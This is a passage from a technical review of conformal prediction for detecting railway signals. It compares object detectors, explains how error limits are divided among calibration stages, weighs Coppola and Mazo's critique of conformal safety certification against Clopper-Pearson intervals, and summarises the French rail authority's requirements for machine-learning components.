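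| Detector | Detected signals only | All signals |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned on railway images | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| YOLOv5m, as supplied | 1.35 | Impossible |
| DETR, fine-tuned on railway images | 1.61 | 3.36 |
| DETR, as supplied | 1.81 | Impossible |
| DiffusionDet, as supplied | 1.53 | 3.22 |

The fine-tuned YOLOv5m looks best in the middle column, which counts only detected signals, because it drew few boxes and placed them accurately. It is one of the worst detectors when missed signals also count, because its boxes must then be enlarged enormously to cover them. An engineer who compared the detectors only on detected signals would have chosen it anyway. For two detectors, no margin was large enough, because too many images with signals had no box to enlarge.

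A map can reduce the danger of missed lights. The Karlsruhe car uses a map that gives the position of each light, and it assumes red when the state is unknown, which amounts to returning all the colours for an undetected light. Thomas and Conrad recommend similar checks against maps and satellite positioning for trains. These methods work as long as the map is current and the vehicle can locate itself.

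### Dividing the allowed errors among the stages

Neither railway study from 2023 guarantees anything about which signal is showing. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* adds that guarantee with a method that calibrates the detector in two steps:

1. Choose the lowest confidence at which the system keeps a box, so that the average loss from missing boxes stays within its limit.
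2. Given that choice, find the margin around each box and the cutoff for each label, so that the losses for position and class stay within theirs.

The second step reuses the calibration images from the first, which could bias the result. To prevent this, the method computes two confidence cutoffs. It calibrates the margins and label sets with the stricter cutoff, which keeps fewer boxes, and uses the more lenient one in operation. This makes the margins and label sets conservative.

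If the limits for position and class are each 5 percent, the larger of the two losses averages at most their sum, 10 percent, per image. Adding a 2 percent limit for missing boxes brings the total for all three stages to 12 percent. The designer may divide the total in any way that meets the method's conditions, such as by allowing more error in position than in class, but must do so before looking at the calibration data.

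A light that the detector fails to box can't get a correct label, so it also counts as an error against the later limits. The limit for class must be at least the limit for missing boxes plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of images. With 1,000 images and a 2 percent limit for missing boxes, the limit for class can't go below 2.1 percent. A designer who wants to miss the true class only 0.1 percent of the time has to improve the detector first.

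The limit for missing boxes is also weaker than it sounds. Two of the proposed losses only measure whether the system keeps at least as many boxes as there are objects, so a false box around a tail light can make up for a missed signal. The theory also assumes that the detector produces enough boxes in every image once the confidence cutoff is low enough, which can fail if the detector never picks up a dim signal.

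Such limits are loose for railway signals, which Andéol and Masséna have used the method to detect. If each image shows one signal and a train passes 20 signals an hour, a combined limit of 10 percent allows two errors an hour. In the larger 2023 study, Andéol and colleagues thought it unlikely that conformal prediction alone could achieve a low enough risk, and their results support that view.

### Whether conformal prediction can certify a system

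Some researchers run a controller many times, score each run as safe or unsafe, and use Vovk's theorem to put an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe run. Coppola and Mazo make the more basic objection that this is invalid, because the theorem concerns how often a prediction set is right and doesn't estimate how often the system fails.

Their example has only two test runs. The prediction set for the next run is {safe, unsafe} if both test runs were unsafe, and {safe} otherwise. Suppose the system fails 60 percent of the time and an engineer wants to show that it fails at most 50 percent of the time. The theorem guarantees that the set has at least 50 percent coverage in at least a quarter of all repetitions of the experiment. This holds because both runs fail in 36 percent of repetitions, and the set is then {safe, unsafe}, which is always right. In the other 64 percent, the set is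 {safe}, which is right only 40 percent of the time. An engineer who takes {safe} to show that the system fails at most 50 percent of the time would therefore be wrong in every one of those repetitions.

Coppola and Mazo recommend a standard confidence interval for a proportion instead, such as Clopper and Pearson's from 1934. Its upper limit is the failure probability at which the chance of seeing as few failures as were observed falls to the cutoff for ruling that probability out, for example 5 percent.

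Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, whose 2024 paper is among those criticised, had claimed that the two methods coincide when every run is either safe or unsafe. Coppola and Mazo reject this, but the arithmetic partly supports it. Suppose an engineer plans 299 runs, sets α at 1/300, and certifies the system only if the prediction set is {safe}, which requires that no run fails. A system that fails more than 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 299 runs and being wrongly certified. Clopper and Pearson's method gives the same 1 percent limit after 299 safe runs. The two-run example looks absurd because its settings allow wrong certification up to 75 percent of the time.

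The certification rule can therefore be sound, but its justification is an ordinary statistical test. The conformal version also gives less information. After one failure in 299 runs, it returns {safe, unsafe}, while Clopper and Pearson's method still gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the failure rate.

The objection doesn't affect the bound that links coverage of colours to safe actions. Still, we think Coppola and Mazo's advice is right for a finished vehicle. Counting unsafe actions in new tests is simpler, and the count includes those caused by missed lights, lights for the wrong lane and mistakes in the list of safe actions. If 3,000 independent approaches produce no unsafe action, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent per approach. But counting doesn't solve the shortage of data, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ an hour this way would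 take 30 million hours without a failure.

### What the French rail authority asks for

EPSF authorises whole vehicles or whole trackside installations, so it would never approve a signal classifier on its own. It acknowledges having no expertise in machine learning and offers its requirements as a basis for discussion.

EPSF first requires a demonstrated level of accuracy for each output within a stated scope of use, which specifies such things as maximum speed, daylight and weather. This suits conformal prediction, which needs calibration images from the conditions in which the system will work. Because the requirement applies to each output, overall coverage alone is not enough. An output also counts as accurate only if it arrives in time to be useful, and coverage does not measure delay. Boucault and colleagues doubt that a formal proof of accuracy is possible and expect the demonstration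 to be partly statistical. They leave open how many tests would be enough.

The authority also wants operators to monitor whether accuracy lasts. With α = 0.001, a train would make about 10 misses in 10,000 signals at the expected rate and 20 if the rate had doubled. That difference is just large enough for a reasonably reliable alarm, but one train passing 20 signals an hour would need 500 hours to pass 10,000. A fleet could pass that many within days, provided someone establishes what each signal actually showed.

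After an accident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the system did. EPSF concludes that learning should stop before the system enters service and that a robust recorder should store its input data. This complicates the use of methods that adjust their threshold in service. An operator could record the threshold with each image so that investigators could rebuild the prediction set, but the authority would still have to accept a component that changes after approval.

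EPSF also requires that people have the skills and tools to question the system's output, both while driving and after an incident. Investigators could see from a stored set of {red, green} that the classifier was uncertain about a signal, but they would need other tools to find out why.
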